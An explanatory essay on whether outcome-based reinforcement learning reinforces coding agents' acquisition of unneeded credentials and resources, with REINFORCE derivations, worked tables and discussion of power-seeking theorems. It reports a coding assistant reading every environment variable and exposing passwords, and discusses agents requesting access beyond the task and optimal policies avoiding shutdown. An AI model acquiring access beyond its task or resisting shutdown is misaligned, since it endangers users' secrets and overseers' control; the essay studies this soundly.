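# Do expected policy gradients wash out credit for acquisition that did not cause success?

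## How outcome-based training credits an agent's actions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies now use it to turn language models into agents, which work through a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Often the agent receives a single score at the end, which shows only whether it completed the task.

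A successful attempt usually contains steps that did not contribute to the success. The agent opens files it did not need, follows a wrong idea before backing out, and sometimes acquires things along the way, such as a password or a larger computing budget. Working out which steps deserve credit is called "credit assignment", and the simplest training methods do little of this because they reinforce the whole attempt. Some AI safety researchers worry that an agent might learn to acquire access and resources merely because it happened to do so on the way to succeeding. A common reply is that unhelpful acquisition also occurs in failed attempts, so over enough attempts the pushes toward and away from it should cancel. Judging that reply requires knowing which actions a single training update affects, and how.

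### Policy, episode and reward

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. It is written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. For a language-model agent, the situation is roughly the task description plus everything that has happened so far. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training changes.

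The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces logits, which can be any number at all, and a fixed function turns them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no choice with a single logit z, the probability of "yes" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

so that z = 0 gives 50%, and raising or lowering z moves the probability towards 1 or 0 without ever reaching them. With more than two options, a function called softmax does the same job: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total.

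An episode is one complete attempt at a task, written as a sequence of states and actions τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₙ, aₙ). The outcome reward R(τ) is a single score for the whole episode, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. The goal of training is to increase J(θ), the average of R over the episodes that the policy produces. The policy gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in parameter space that increases this average fastest.

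Most of what follows uses the example of a coding agent that is given a bug to fix. Before it starts, the agent may request extra credentials, such as write access to a production database that the bug report never mentions. It then works on the bug, and its reward depends only on whether automated tests pass.

Real agents do similar things. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* (November 2026), a coding assistant that could not find its usual configuration file then read every environment variable on the computer, which exposed further passwords. The incident is an example of the behaviour, but it does not establish the cause.

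### One update, step by step

The basic method for estimating the policy gradient is REINFORCE, which works from sampled episodes. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the update for a single action. Summed over an episode with one reward at the end, it becomes

θ ← θ + α · R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the log-probability gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely in that situation. The logarithm compensates for how seldom rare actions occur, because the gradient of log π equals the gradient of π divided by π, which gives a rare action a bigger push each time it occurs. Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a 2026 course lecture, describes the formula as an "imitation gradient, but weighted by reward".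 The update trains the policy to copy its own past actions in proportion to how well the attempt went.

For the yes-or-no choice, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit z is a − p, where a is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A "yes" therefore pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 − p, and a "no" pushes it down in proportion to p.

In one episode of the coding example, the agent requests the credentials, edits the wrong file, undoes the edit, then finds and fixes the bug. The tests pass, so R = 1. We set α = 0.1, which is far too large for real training but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. We also assume that each choice has its own logit, although choices in a real network share parameters, which makes the updates much more complicated. The updates for three of the actions are as follows.

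| Action in the successful episode | Probability before | Push on its logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request extra credentials | 0.300 | +0.070 | 0.315 |
| Edit the wrong file | 0.200 | +0.080 | 0.213 |
| Fix the bug | 0.600 | +0.040 | 0.610 |

The wrong edit gets the largest push of the three because it was the least likely action beforehand, not because it was wrong. All three have the same multiplier, α · R = 0.1, and differ only in 1 − p. Santana gives the example of a walking robot that faces a gap in the floor, where one rewarded jump at the same learning rate raises the probability of jumping there from 0.731 to 0.780.

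Had the tests failed, R would have been 0 and this version of REINFORCE would have changed nothing. That is a slow and noisy way to learn, so practitioners subtract a baseline b, a reference value for how well the policy usually does:

θ ← θ + α · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

With a baseline of b = 0.5, success multiplies every log-probability gradient by +0.5 and failure by −0.5. The probability of a credential request now falls from 0.300 to 0.293 if the episode containing it fails, and rises to 0.307 if the episode succeeds. The baseline can depend on the situation but not on the action chosen. Subtracting such a baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average, because the action probabilities sum to 1.

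The ideal multiplier for an action would be its advantage, which is how much better that action does on average than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the average reward after taking action a in situation s and then following the policy. V(s) is the average reward from s without fixing the action, and the advantage of a is Q(s, a) − V(s). If the coding agent succeeds half the time from s, and also half the time when it requests credentials there, the advantage of the request is zero, whatever happened in any one episode. Training estimates the advantage from a single noisy sample, R − b, and applies the same sample to every step.

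### Why every action gets the same multiplier

The multiplier R − b is the same for every step in an episode. *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimization in OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial, shows that each action needs credit only for the rewards that come after it. This well-known refinement helps a lot when rewards arrive throughout the episode. But if the only reward comes at the end, the future reward is R at both step 1 and step 50, so every action still gets the same multiplier. A discount factor would shrink the credit of early actions by a fixed proportion per step, whether or not those actions were useful.

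Most reinforcement learning on language models works this way. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists REINFORCE and GRPO as methods that give every token (a word or piece of a word) the same signal. GRPO, a common algorithm, scores each response against others to the same prompt. PPO, another widely used algorithm, estimates a separate advantage for each token, using a second network that predicts the reward.

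*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes outcome-based training of coding agents at Xiaomi. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If 4 of the 16 pass, each passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Every token the model wrote during an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so a clean fix and a fix that also rewrites unrelated code both get +0.75 if both pass.

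Dong and colleagues have a second model inspect the passing attempts, rank them on qualities such as minimality and side effects, and move credit from the worse attempts to the better ones. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the number of turns and the length of attempts grew rapidly during training without the grading, while the number of turns stayed roughly stable with it. This is consistent with needless steps accumulating under a pass-or-fail score, but attempts could also lengthen because extra checking sometimes saves a task from failing. The credit still attaches to whole attempts, so an unneeded credential request inside a highly ranked fix would get more credit than before unless the grader noticed it and marked the attempt down.

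Outcome-based credit gets cruder as episodes get longer. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment methods, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A bad tool call on turn 3 can make such an episode fail, and the dozens of sound actions after it then receive the same penalty.

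In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy criticized how outcome-based training assigns credit. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, training raises the probability of every token in those three, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts were good. Scoring each step separately could address this, but it requires a person or model to judge the steps, and Karpathy recalled a language-model judge that gave full marks to solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh".

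Karpathy calls the result noise, and noise shrinks relative to the signal as attempts accumulate. A wrong turn that makes success less likely will also appear in many of the 97 failures, where training with a baseline lowers its probability. His remark is therefore right about any single episode but doesn't settle what happens on average. To support the worry about acquisition, we also need a reason why credit for a useless credential request would survive the averaging.

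### Actions after the result is settled

OpenAI's *Proof for Don’t Let the Past Distract You*, a supplement to the tutorial, shows that a reward received before an action contributes nothing, on average, to that action's credit. Suppose the agent submits its patch, the tests pass, and only then does it request the credentials. The basic formula still multiplies that request by R. But even with the past fixed, including the reward, the agent draws its next action from the policy with the usual probabilities, so the pushes for requesting and for not requesting cancel on average.

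The supplement uses an example to show that information about what happens after a choice can completely change the choice's probability, while information about what happened before does not. Every morning, you either go for a jog or go to work early, with equal probability. Knowing everything that happened up to yesterday doesn't change those odds. But if you know that you arrived at work early today, the probability that you jogged is zero.

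Dropping late actions from the sum therefore doesn't change the average update. Leaving them in only adds noise because, as OpenAI points out, those terms have zero mean but nonzero variance. Language-model training often leaves them in. Dong and colleagues, for example, spread the advantage over all the tokens in the attempt, which would include anything the agent did after its last edit to the code.

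In the running example, the agent requests credentials before it starts the work, so the shortcut fails. The credentials may have helped, so learning that an episode succeeded may change the odds that the agent had asked for them. Whether the credit for an early request averages to zero depends on whether the request changes the chance of success.

### What counts as acquisition

Acquisition here means an action that gains resources, access, permissions or options beyond what the current step needs, such as asking for production access before reading the bug report. Logging in with a password that the next command requires does not count. People care about acquisition because access and resources serve almost any later aim. The 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open.

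Alex Turner (posting as TurnTrout) argues that agents may come to seek power for its own sake. One of his premises is that training "reinforces acquisition". That claim can mean quite different things, so two narrower terms are necessary.

Incidental acquisition is acquisition in a successful episode that would have succeeded without it. The log may not be enough to establish what would have happened in that episode without the acquisition. Zhang shows that one can measure the effect of a single action by restoring the exact situation before it and running the episode onward many times with and without the action. From text logs alone, it can be impossible to tell even whether the action helps or hurts. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden factor always determines the action and every recorded episode succeeds, so the records are consistent with either effect.

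Acquisition is neutral if it does not change the probability of success, averaged over episodes. In symbols, Q(s, request) = Q(s, no request), so the advantage of the request is zero.

Incidental acquisition makes no difference to the result of a particular episode, while neutral acquisition makes no difference to the success rate on average. If an agent requests credentials in ten successful attempts, leaves them unused in nine and needs them in the tenth, the request is incidental nine times but not neutral. A request that saves some attempts and derails others equally often is neutral, even though it decided the result each time. The policy gradient depends on the average effect, so the argument that useless credit cancels is strongest for neutral acquisition. An acquisition that was incidental in the episodes someone inspected may not be neutral.

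## The argument that incidental credit cancels on average

Karpathy's 2016 tutorial explains why this kind of training works despite noisy credit, which he complained about to Patel nine years later. His example is a small neural network that learns to play Pong, a video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. On each frame the network moves its paddle up or down. Suppose it plays 100 games of 200 frames each, wins 12 and loses 88. Training then makes all 2,400 moves from the won games more likely and all 17,600 moves from the lost games less likely, whether or not each move affected the result.

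Karpathy acknowledges that the network may bounce the ball well on frame 50 and miss it on frame 150, in which case training discourages a good bounce. He answers that a good bounce makes a win slightly more likely, so over thousands or millions of games it gets more encouragement than discouragement. That isn't literally true of a player that loses 88 games in 100, since even its best moves mostly occur in lost games. But the other moves available at that moment occur in lost games even more often, so training discourages them more, and the good bounce becomes more likely relative to them. After roughly 200,000 games, Karpathy's network played slightly better than the game's built-in opponent.

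In the same game, the bounce that wins a point may come about 20 frames before the ball gets past the opponent, and nothing the paddle does in between affects that point. Training encourages those idle moves too whenever the network wins. If a good bounce becomes more likely over many games because it helps, an idle move should become no more likely on average. A short calculation shows that the same is true of a credential request that doesn't affect whether a coding agent fixes its bug.

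### The average push on one choice

Suppose the coding agent requests extra credentials with probability p. As before, a is 1 if it makes the request and 0 if not. An episode with reward R then changes the logit for making the request by R · (a − p), leaving out the step size α.

Start with the factor a − p alone. With probability p it equals 1 − p, and with probability 1 − p it equals −p, so its average is

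p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

The same holds for any number of options. OpenAI's tutorial proves it from the fact that probabilities always sum to 1. Changing the parameters can't change that total, so the gradients of the individual probabilities must add up to zero. Averaging ∇ log π over the policy's own choices gives this sum, because multiplying each ∇ log π by π gives ∇π. A reward that doesn't depend on the agent's choice would therefore, on average, leave the probabilities of each option unchanged.

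Now bring in the reward. R depends on everything the agent does afterwards, perhaps 50 further steps of searching and editing, but for this calculation all of that collapses into two averages. Let Q₁ be the average reward when the agent requests the credentials and Q₀ the average when it doesn't. The average push is

p · (1 − p) · Q₁ + (1 − p) · (−p) · Q₀ = p(1 − p)(Q₁ − Q₀)

When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Q₁ and Q₀ are the two success probabilities. If the request is neutral, they are equal and the average push is zero, however often the agent makes the request and however easy the task is.

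*Report on Learning Rules for Discrete-valued Networks* (2023) derives the same result for a single yes-or-no unit in a network. Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the unit should fire more often exactly when firing leads to a higher average reward than not firing. This factor affects only the speed of learning. It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because a policy that almost always does the same thing yields little evidence about the alternative.

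The request's advantage is, by definition, (1 − p)(Q₁ − Q₀), so the average push equals p times the advantage. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* derives the same product for a choice among any number of options.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the name REINFORCE and proved the general theorem that the algorithm's average update equals the step size times the true gradient of expected reward. The proof covers the case where one reward arrives at the end of an episode. Williams also remarks that this version of the algorithm is especially slow because it spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past steps. Williams thus accepted that credit within each episode is crude, and proved only that the crudeness averages out.

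### A thousand episodes

Suppose the agent requests credentials in 10% of episodes and succeeds half the time whether it requests them or not. The table below shows the pushes on the request's logit in 1,000 episodes with exactly the expected proportions. The right-hand column subtracts a baseline of 0.5 from the reward.

| Episodes | Number | Push per episode, no baseline | Total, no baseline | Total, baseline 0.5 |
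|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, succeeds | 50 | +0.9 | +45 | +22.5 |
| Requests, fails | 50 | 0 | 0 | −22.5 |
| No request, succeeds | 450 | −0.1 | −45 | −22.5 |
| No request, fails | 450 | 0 | 0 | +22.5 |
| All | 1,000 | | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying every entry by the step size gives the actual change in the logit, which is still zero.

TurnTrout's claim that training repeatedly reinforces an agent for past power-seeking is correct about the 50 episodes in the first row. Each of them makes another request much more likely, because the request was unusual. But there are nine times as many successes without a request, and each of those lowers the probability of a request by a ninth as much, so the two effects cancel.

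The table shows that when the algorithm uses a baseline, training punishes useless acquisition in failed attempts, which is how people usually explain the cancellation. Without a baseline, failures change nothing, and the credit cancels against successes in which the agent left the credentials alone. Reinforcing those successes makes "no request" more likely and so a request less likely.

The overall success rate doesn't matter either. An agent that nearly always succeeds is rewarded more often, but this doesn't make it pick up more useless habits on average. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time with or without the credentials. The 90 successes with a request now contribute 90 × 0.9 = +81, and the 810 successes without one contribute 810 × (−0.1) = −81, which cancel.

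The sum is not zero when the credentials affect success. If they raise the success rate from 50% to 60%, the agent succeeds in 60 of the 100 episodes with a request. Those successes contribute +54, and the episodes without a request still contribute −45, so the sum is +9, which matches the formula (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the credentials lower the success rate to 40%, perhaps because the agent gets sidetracked in the production database, the sum is −9.

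### Why this resembles a randomised trial

Sampling actions from a policy during training works much like random assignment in a drug trial. Researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random so that the sicker patients don't collect in one group. Any difference in how the groups fare must then come from the drug or from chance. In training, the network uses what the agent has seen so far to compute a probability of requesting credentials, and a random number generator determines whether the agent makes the request. Among episodes that reach the same situation, those with a request and those without therefore differ systematically only in the request and its consequences.

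*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the randomised controlled trial, which it traces to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work on crops, as a reinforcement learning algorithm that picks every action with equal probability for a fixed number of episodes. It also covers trials that randomise each subject again at every stage of treatment. An agent's 50-step episode is a trial of this kind with 50 stages.

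It does no harm if a policy requests credentials 10% of the time instead of 50%. *Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) points out that a trial can use any probabilities, so long as they don't depend on the subject's characteristics, and that the literature often confuses this condition with equal probability. A 10/90 split only slows the accumulation of evidence about the rarer action.

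The probabilities do depend on the task, which could cause trouble. Suppose the agent requests credentials on 20% of easy bugs and 5% of hard ones, and fixes 80% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones whether or not it requests credentials. Over 1,000 bugs of each kind, it makes 250 requests and succeeds in 170 of those episodes, or 68%. In the other 1,750 episodes it succeeds in 830, or 47%. In the pooled logs, credentials would appear to help a lot, although they have no effect on success.

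The policy gradient avoids this mistake because it measures each action against the probability the policy gave it in that situation. On easy bugs, 160 successes with a request contribute +0.8 each, for a total of +128, and 640 successes without one contribute −0.2 each, for a total of −128. On hard bugs the totals are +9.5 and −9.5. The contributions cancel within each kind of bug, as they would in two separate trials that each showed no effect.

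Williams describes REINFORCE as measuring the correlation between variations in what each part of a network does and variations in the final reward. More exactly, because a − p averages zero, the average of R · (a − p) is the covariance between the request and the reward in the given situation, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. This covariance is a better guide to cause than most correlations, which may arise because a third factor drives both variables. Here, given what the network has already taken into account, only the random number generator affects the choice.

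In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) draw on the causal inference literature to reach a similar conclusion. They show that an action's advantage can be read as its causal effect on the average reward. They don't need more elaborate tools from causal inference because they assume the agent can see the whole state of its environment, so no hidden factor influences both action and reward.

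A coding agent can't see everything on the computer it works on, but hidden facts can affect its choice of action only through text it has already read. The network computes the action probabilities from that text, and the hidden facts can't affect the random draw. Zhang's example, in which a hidden factor always determines the action, describes a danger in learning from somebody else's records, where nobody knows how the actions were chosen. When a policy trains on its own freshly sampled actions, the probabilities are known.

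### Cancelling is not removing

If the average update is zero, training doesn't change how often the agent does something. On this argument, an agent that requested credentials in 10% of episodes before reinforcement learning will still request them in 10% of episodes afterwards, however good it has become at fixing bugs. The starting rate comes from earlier stages of training, such as imitation of human text and worked examples. So if an agent keeps asking for access it doesn't need, that alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning rewarded the asking. One would have to compare how often it asked before and after reinforcement learning.

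The same issue comes up with the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of this text is useless and survives because nothing pushes the model to drop it. The post includes an experiment by Andy Arditi with a model trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a simple undisclosed rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. After training, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. When Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning.

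The post takes this as a sign that the model no longer needed its reasoning, and attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the drop is large, at 18 to 26 percentage points, and the experiment doesn't rule out that the reasoning still helped. The cancellation argument would apply to the reasoning only if the reasoning had stopped making any difference. The post also argues that training can reinforce useless text that happens to accompany right answers, rather than merely let it survive.

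According to the post, a penalty on length would probably remove the useless reasoning, and in the loan task the model might end up writing no reasoning. Similarly, if every acquisition request reduces the reward by a small amount c and changes nothing else, then Q₁ − Q₀ = −c and the average push is −p(1 − p)c, so the habit declines.

The request rate declines slowly, though. The average update to the logit shrinks as requests become rarer, and a given change in the logit moves a small probability less than one near 50%. With a penalty of 0.01 per request and a step size of 0.1, average updates would take about 12,000 episodes to lower the rate from 10% to 5%, and about another 83,000 to lower it to 1%.

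Some penalties arise without anyone designing them. The post suggests that attempts fail when they overrun the time limit or the model's maximum text length, which may teach a model to use fewer words. A credential request that uses up a scarce step would likewise slightly lower the chance of success, so it would no longer be neutral. When steps are plentiful and a request takes one line, the reduction may be close to zero.

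### The four premises

The calculation is valid, so any dispute has to be about whether it describes real training. It relies on four premises.

1. Acquisition does not change the odds of success. The acquisition has to be neutral, with Q₁ = Q₀, in each situation where the agent might make it, and not merely incidental in the successes that someone inspected.

2. Sampling noise is negligible. The table assumed exactly 50 successes with a request, but a real run of 1,000 episodes would typically miss a total of zero by about 7 in one direction or the other. A statistician running a trial can call such a difference insignificant and leave the treatment alone, whereas training applies whatever difference the sample happens to show.

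3. The algorithm's average update is the true gradient. Williams proved this for REINFORCE, on the conditions that the baseline doesn't depend on the action chosen and that every parameter has the same step size. The algorithms that companies use on language models add further adjustments to the rewards and the updates, and the proof doesn't automatically carry over.

4. The policy can change its rate of acquiring without changing anything else. Giving the request its own logit guaranteed this. In a real network the same weights produce many behaviours, and a request may be part of a plan whose other steps do help.

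The fourth premise, that the policy chooses the parts of an action independently given the situation, is the easiest to overlook because the usual notation leaves it implicit. *Factored Policy Gradients* (Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh, 2021) states it explicitly. The paper studies agents whose actions and rewards both have several parts, such as a trader who quotes prices for many assets and earns a separate profit on each. The price quoted for one asset does not affect the profit from another. The terms that pair them "do not contribute to learning, but do contribute towards variance", and deleting them leaves the average update unchanged. This is a more general form of the cancellation argument, and its proof requires that independence.

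Geodesic gives a small example of what happens otherwise. A policy uses a single softmax to choose among three strategies, two that work equally well and one that works worse. The two good strategies have the same advantage, but each logit moves in proportion to probability times advantage, so whichever good strategy started out more common increases its lead over the other. Suppose the two good strategies were "fix the bug" and "request credentials, then fix the bug". If the plain fix was more common at the start, the exact gradient would shift the balance further towards it, even though both strategies earn the same reward.

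So a failed premise doesn't always lead to more acquisition. Credentials that distract the agent violate the first premise, but training will discourage requests for them. Noise can increase or decrease acquisition. The first premise also fails if acquisition raises the odds of success, but then training is working as designed when it reinforces acquisition, and perfect credit assignment would reinforce it too. When one of the other premises fails, an agent can learn to acquire more even though acquiring doesn't increase its reward, and better credit assignment might prevent that.

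## Acquisition that went unused in one success but raises the odds overall

The first premise, that acquisition does not change the odds of success, can be false even if the agent almost never uses what it acquires. Most drivers who carry a spare tyre finish the journey without using it, but drivers with a spare arrive slightly more often than drivers without one. The policy gradient points toward a higher arrival rate, so it reinforces carrying the spare.

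### A spare that sits idle in 97% of successes

Suppose the coding agent can request a spare credential before it starts work. In 3% of episodes its ordinary credential expires halfway through, and the agent then fails unless it holds the spare. When its access lasts, it fixes the bug two thirds of the time. It therefore succeeds in 66.7% of episodes with a spare (Q₁) and 64.7% without one (Q₀), so the difference is D = Q₁ − Q₀ = 0.02.

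The table shows the pushes on the request's logit over 30,000 episodes, without a baseline, for an agent that requests the spare 5% of the time.

| Episodes | Number | Push per episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the spare, succeeds without using it | 970 | +0.95 | +921.5 |
| Requests the spare, needs it and succeeds | 30 | +0.95 | +28.5 |
| No request, succeeds | 18,430 | −0.05 | −921.5 |
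| Fails, with or without a request | 10,570 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 30,000 | | +28.5 |

The credit from the 970 successes in which the spare went unused cancels exactly, as the argument implies, but the credit from the 30 episodes that succeeded only because of the spare does not. The agent can't tell at the start of an episode whether its credential will expire, so the remaining credit makes it more likely to request the spare in every episode.

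Even a method that credited the request only in those 30 episodes would give the same total of +28.5, with much less noise. *TACO* (2026) describes a similar method for tools that return an image, which compares the model's answers before and after a tool call. The call gets positive credit only if it made a wrong answer right, and negative credit if it made a right answer wrong. The average of such comparisons over many episodes estimates D.

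Suppose the agent backs up the database before starting work, and nothing in training ever damages the original. If the backup has no other effect, D is zero, however valuable a backup might be after deployment. But a backup can help without being restored. An agent that sees in its log that a backup exists may try a bolder repair, and Q₁ counts everything the agent does after making the backup. *TACO* likewise counts the extra reasoning that a tool's result prompts as part of the call's value, since the agent gets both the result and the reasoning by calling the tool.

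A duplicate resource helps only when the original fails. If the first spare credential fails 3% of the time, independently of the original, a second spare raises the success rate by 2/3 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0006, about a thirtieth as much as the first spare did. If both spares depend on the same server and always fail together, the second adds nothing. So this mechanism favours having one spare much more than hoarding. It also depends on the agent being unable to get a new credential when the old one expires. If it can get one then, asking in advance gains it almost nothing.

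### How a small effect accumulates

With a step size of 1, the logit rises on average by p(1 − p)D per episode. The probability p itself changes by about p(1 − p) for each unit of logit, so p rises by about p²(1 − p)²D. Adding up the time spent at each value of p gives the number of episodes needed to go from p₀ to p₁ with step size α:

episodes = [F(p₁) − F(p₀)] / (αD), where F(p) = 2 ln(p / (1 − p)) − 1/p + 1/(1 − p)

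Since F(0.5) is 0 and F(0.05) is about −24.8, going from 5% to 50% takes about 24.8/(D × step size) episodes. For the spare credential, where D = 0.02, that is about 1,240 episodes at a step size of 1, or 12,400 at the step size of 0.1 used earlier.

Nearly half of that time is spent climbing from 5% to 10%, because an agent that rarely makes the request rarely gets credit for it. Starting from 1% instead of 5% would make the whole climb more than four times as long. Progress slows again after 50%, and reaching 95% takes another 24.8/D.

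The average update responds to even the smallest effect, although sampling noise can hide it. Halving D doubles the number of episodes needed. The second spare, with D = 0.0006, would need about 41,000 episodes at a step size of 1, and a training run might well end first. The absolute numbers come from a policy with one logit per choice, so they aren't forecasts for a language model. But the calculation shows that a benefit almost nobody would notice in the logs can take an agent from rarely requesting a credential to usually requesting one.

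### What stops the growth

If each request lowers the reward by c, the average push becomes p(1 − p)(D − c). A penalty of 0.01 would halve the growth rate of the spare-credential habit, and one of 0.03 would make the habit shrink. The penalty could be on money spent, or on length if the request makes the episode longer.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives almost the same condition for a system that decides how many tools to give an agent before it starts a task. Adding one more tool and then stopping is worthwhile if the expected gain in task value, divided by the tool's cost, is at least λ, the amount of task value that offsets one unit of cost. When a task requires a particular set of tools, the gain from one more tool is the probability that it completes the set. The paper also proves that ranking tools by usefulness alone can give the wrong answer when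 costs differ, because a tool that is less likely to help may be the better choice if its cost is low enough.

Some training methods penalise tool use directly. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) has a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary for answering the question, and subtracts a penalty for each one that wasn't. Suppose a judge like this penalised the request for the spare credential whenever the agent turned out not to need it. Any penalty above about 0.021 per idle request would outweigh the benefit, because the agent would incur it in 97% of episodes. Training would then discourage a request that raises the success rate. The developer may want that, but showing that a request was unnecessary in one episode doesn't show that it is useless. In *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), a moderate penalty on tool calls improved performance, while a very large one could reduce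 accuracy. Some of the calls discouraged by the moderate penalty were therefore probably harmful.

D also cannot exceed 1 − Q₀, so if the agent already succeeds 99% of the time without requesting a credential, requesting one can add at most 0.01. D shrinks when the agent finds another way around the problem that the acquisition solves, but other improvements at the task can make D larger. If the coding agent learned to fix every bug as long as its access lasted, the spare credential would add 0.03 instead of 0.02, because the agent would then fail only when its credential expired, and the spare would turn each of those failures into a success.

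Something like this may have happened in *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), which studies models that can use tools to examine images. Under standard reinforcement learning, their tool use fell towards zero while accuracy rose, but removing the tools from the start lowered the final accuracy. One reading is that the tools helped early in training, until the models learned to manage without them. An action's D can therefore change during training, and a habit that training builds early may fade later in the same run.

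### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al.) gives one general reason to expect acquisition to raise the odds of success. The paper defines the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from that state onwards, across a range of possible reward functions.

The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to one state or right to either of two, and it stays for good in the state it reaches. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is on the right. An agent that cares mainly about the long run should therefore go right under most assignments. Shutdown is like the single state on the left, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown when there are many alternatives.

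Turner and his colleagues don't claim that gaining power is always worthwhile, and they give an example of an environment where it is a detour for most reward functions. They also say their results apply only to optimal policies in finite environments, although they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely.

The theorems do not measure D in a training task. They cover many possible reward functions, but a training run has only one. They also describe the best possible policy, while the gradient compares average results under the agent's current policy. If the coding agent does not know how to use a production database, access to it does not raise the success rate, even if an optimal agent would find it extremely useful.

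The philosopher David Thorstad objects to using these theorems to predict behaviour at all. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that counting the ways to swap rewards tells us little about any particular agent. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but Thorstad does not think he could easily have become that person. Whether an artificial agent could easily have had different values depends on how it learns and what it is trained on, and the theorem models neither. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he similarly objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent and choose its rewards.

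Thorstad (2026) also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep. Dreamland offers so many options that, by the same counting, most agents should go there and never leave. If they would, replacing shutdown with Dreamland would be an easy fix for the threat. If a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, the number of options was never a good guide to its behaviour.

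These objections weaken the argument from training less, because it doesn't count reward functions. Adding a thousand sheep-counting states to the coding environment would not change how often a spare credential saves a bug fix. But Thorstad is right to ask for facts about the training environment, since they determine whether D is positive. He is also mainly arguing against a much stronger claim, that agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity, and a benefit of two percentage points from a spare credential is no evidence for that claim.

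Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker version of the idea. In his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. A free credential fits this description because the agent can always ignore it, so its D can't be negative for a perfectly rational agent.

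Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that we often can't rank such choices by power. In his example, there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally prefers the first position, while an agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest prefers the second. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, we can't say which position is more attractive.

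Tarsney concludes that power predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is useful for nearly any goal. A coding agent deciding whether to use a step to get a credential is far from that position. But its training reward is known, so one can compare success rates with and without the credential rather than guess from general principles whether access helps.

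### Measurements of whether access helps

Feng and colleagues made such a comparison on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. The agent succeeded 67% of the time when it had exactly the look-up tools a task required, 24% when one required tool was removed, and 58% when it had all seven look-up tools. The required tool therefore raised the success rate by 43 percentage points, while the surplus tools seem to have either made no difference or lowered it. The nine-point drop may be chance, since another selection of tools that also scored 67% did not differ detectably from full access. Still, real agents may not ignore tools they don't need, whereas Tarsney's ideal agent would. The differences are causal because the experimenters chose which tools the agent had, but the agent wasn't in training and didn't ask for the tools.

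*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) comes closest to measuring D during training. Its models answer questions about images and can call a tool that crops and zooms. The paper separately measures how much calling the tool helps on questions the model would otherwise get wrong (the gain) and how much it hurts on questions the model would otherwise get right (the harm). D for a tool call is roughly the gain minus the harm. With a reward based only on the final answer, one of the models kept some of the gain while the harm fell. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool increased both the gain and the harm. Across the experiments, training reduced the harm more reliably than it produced lasting gains, so D rose largely because the harm fell.

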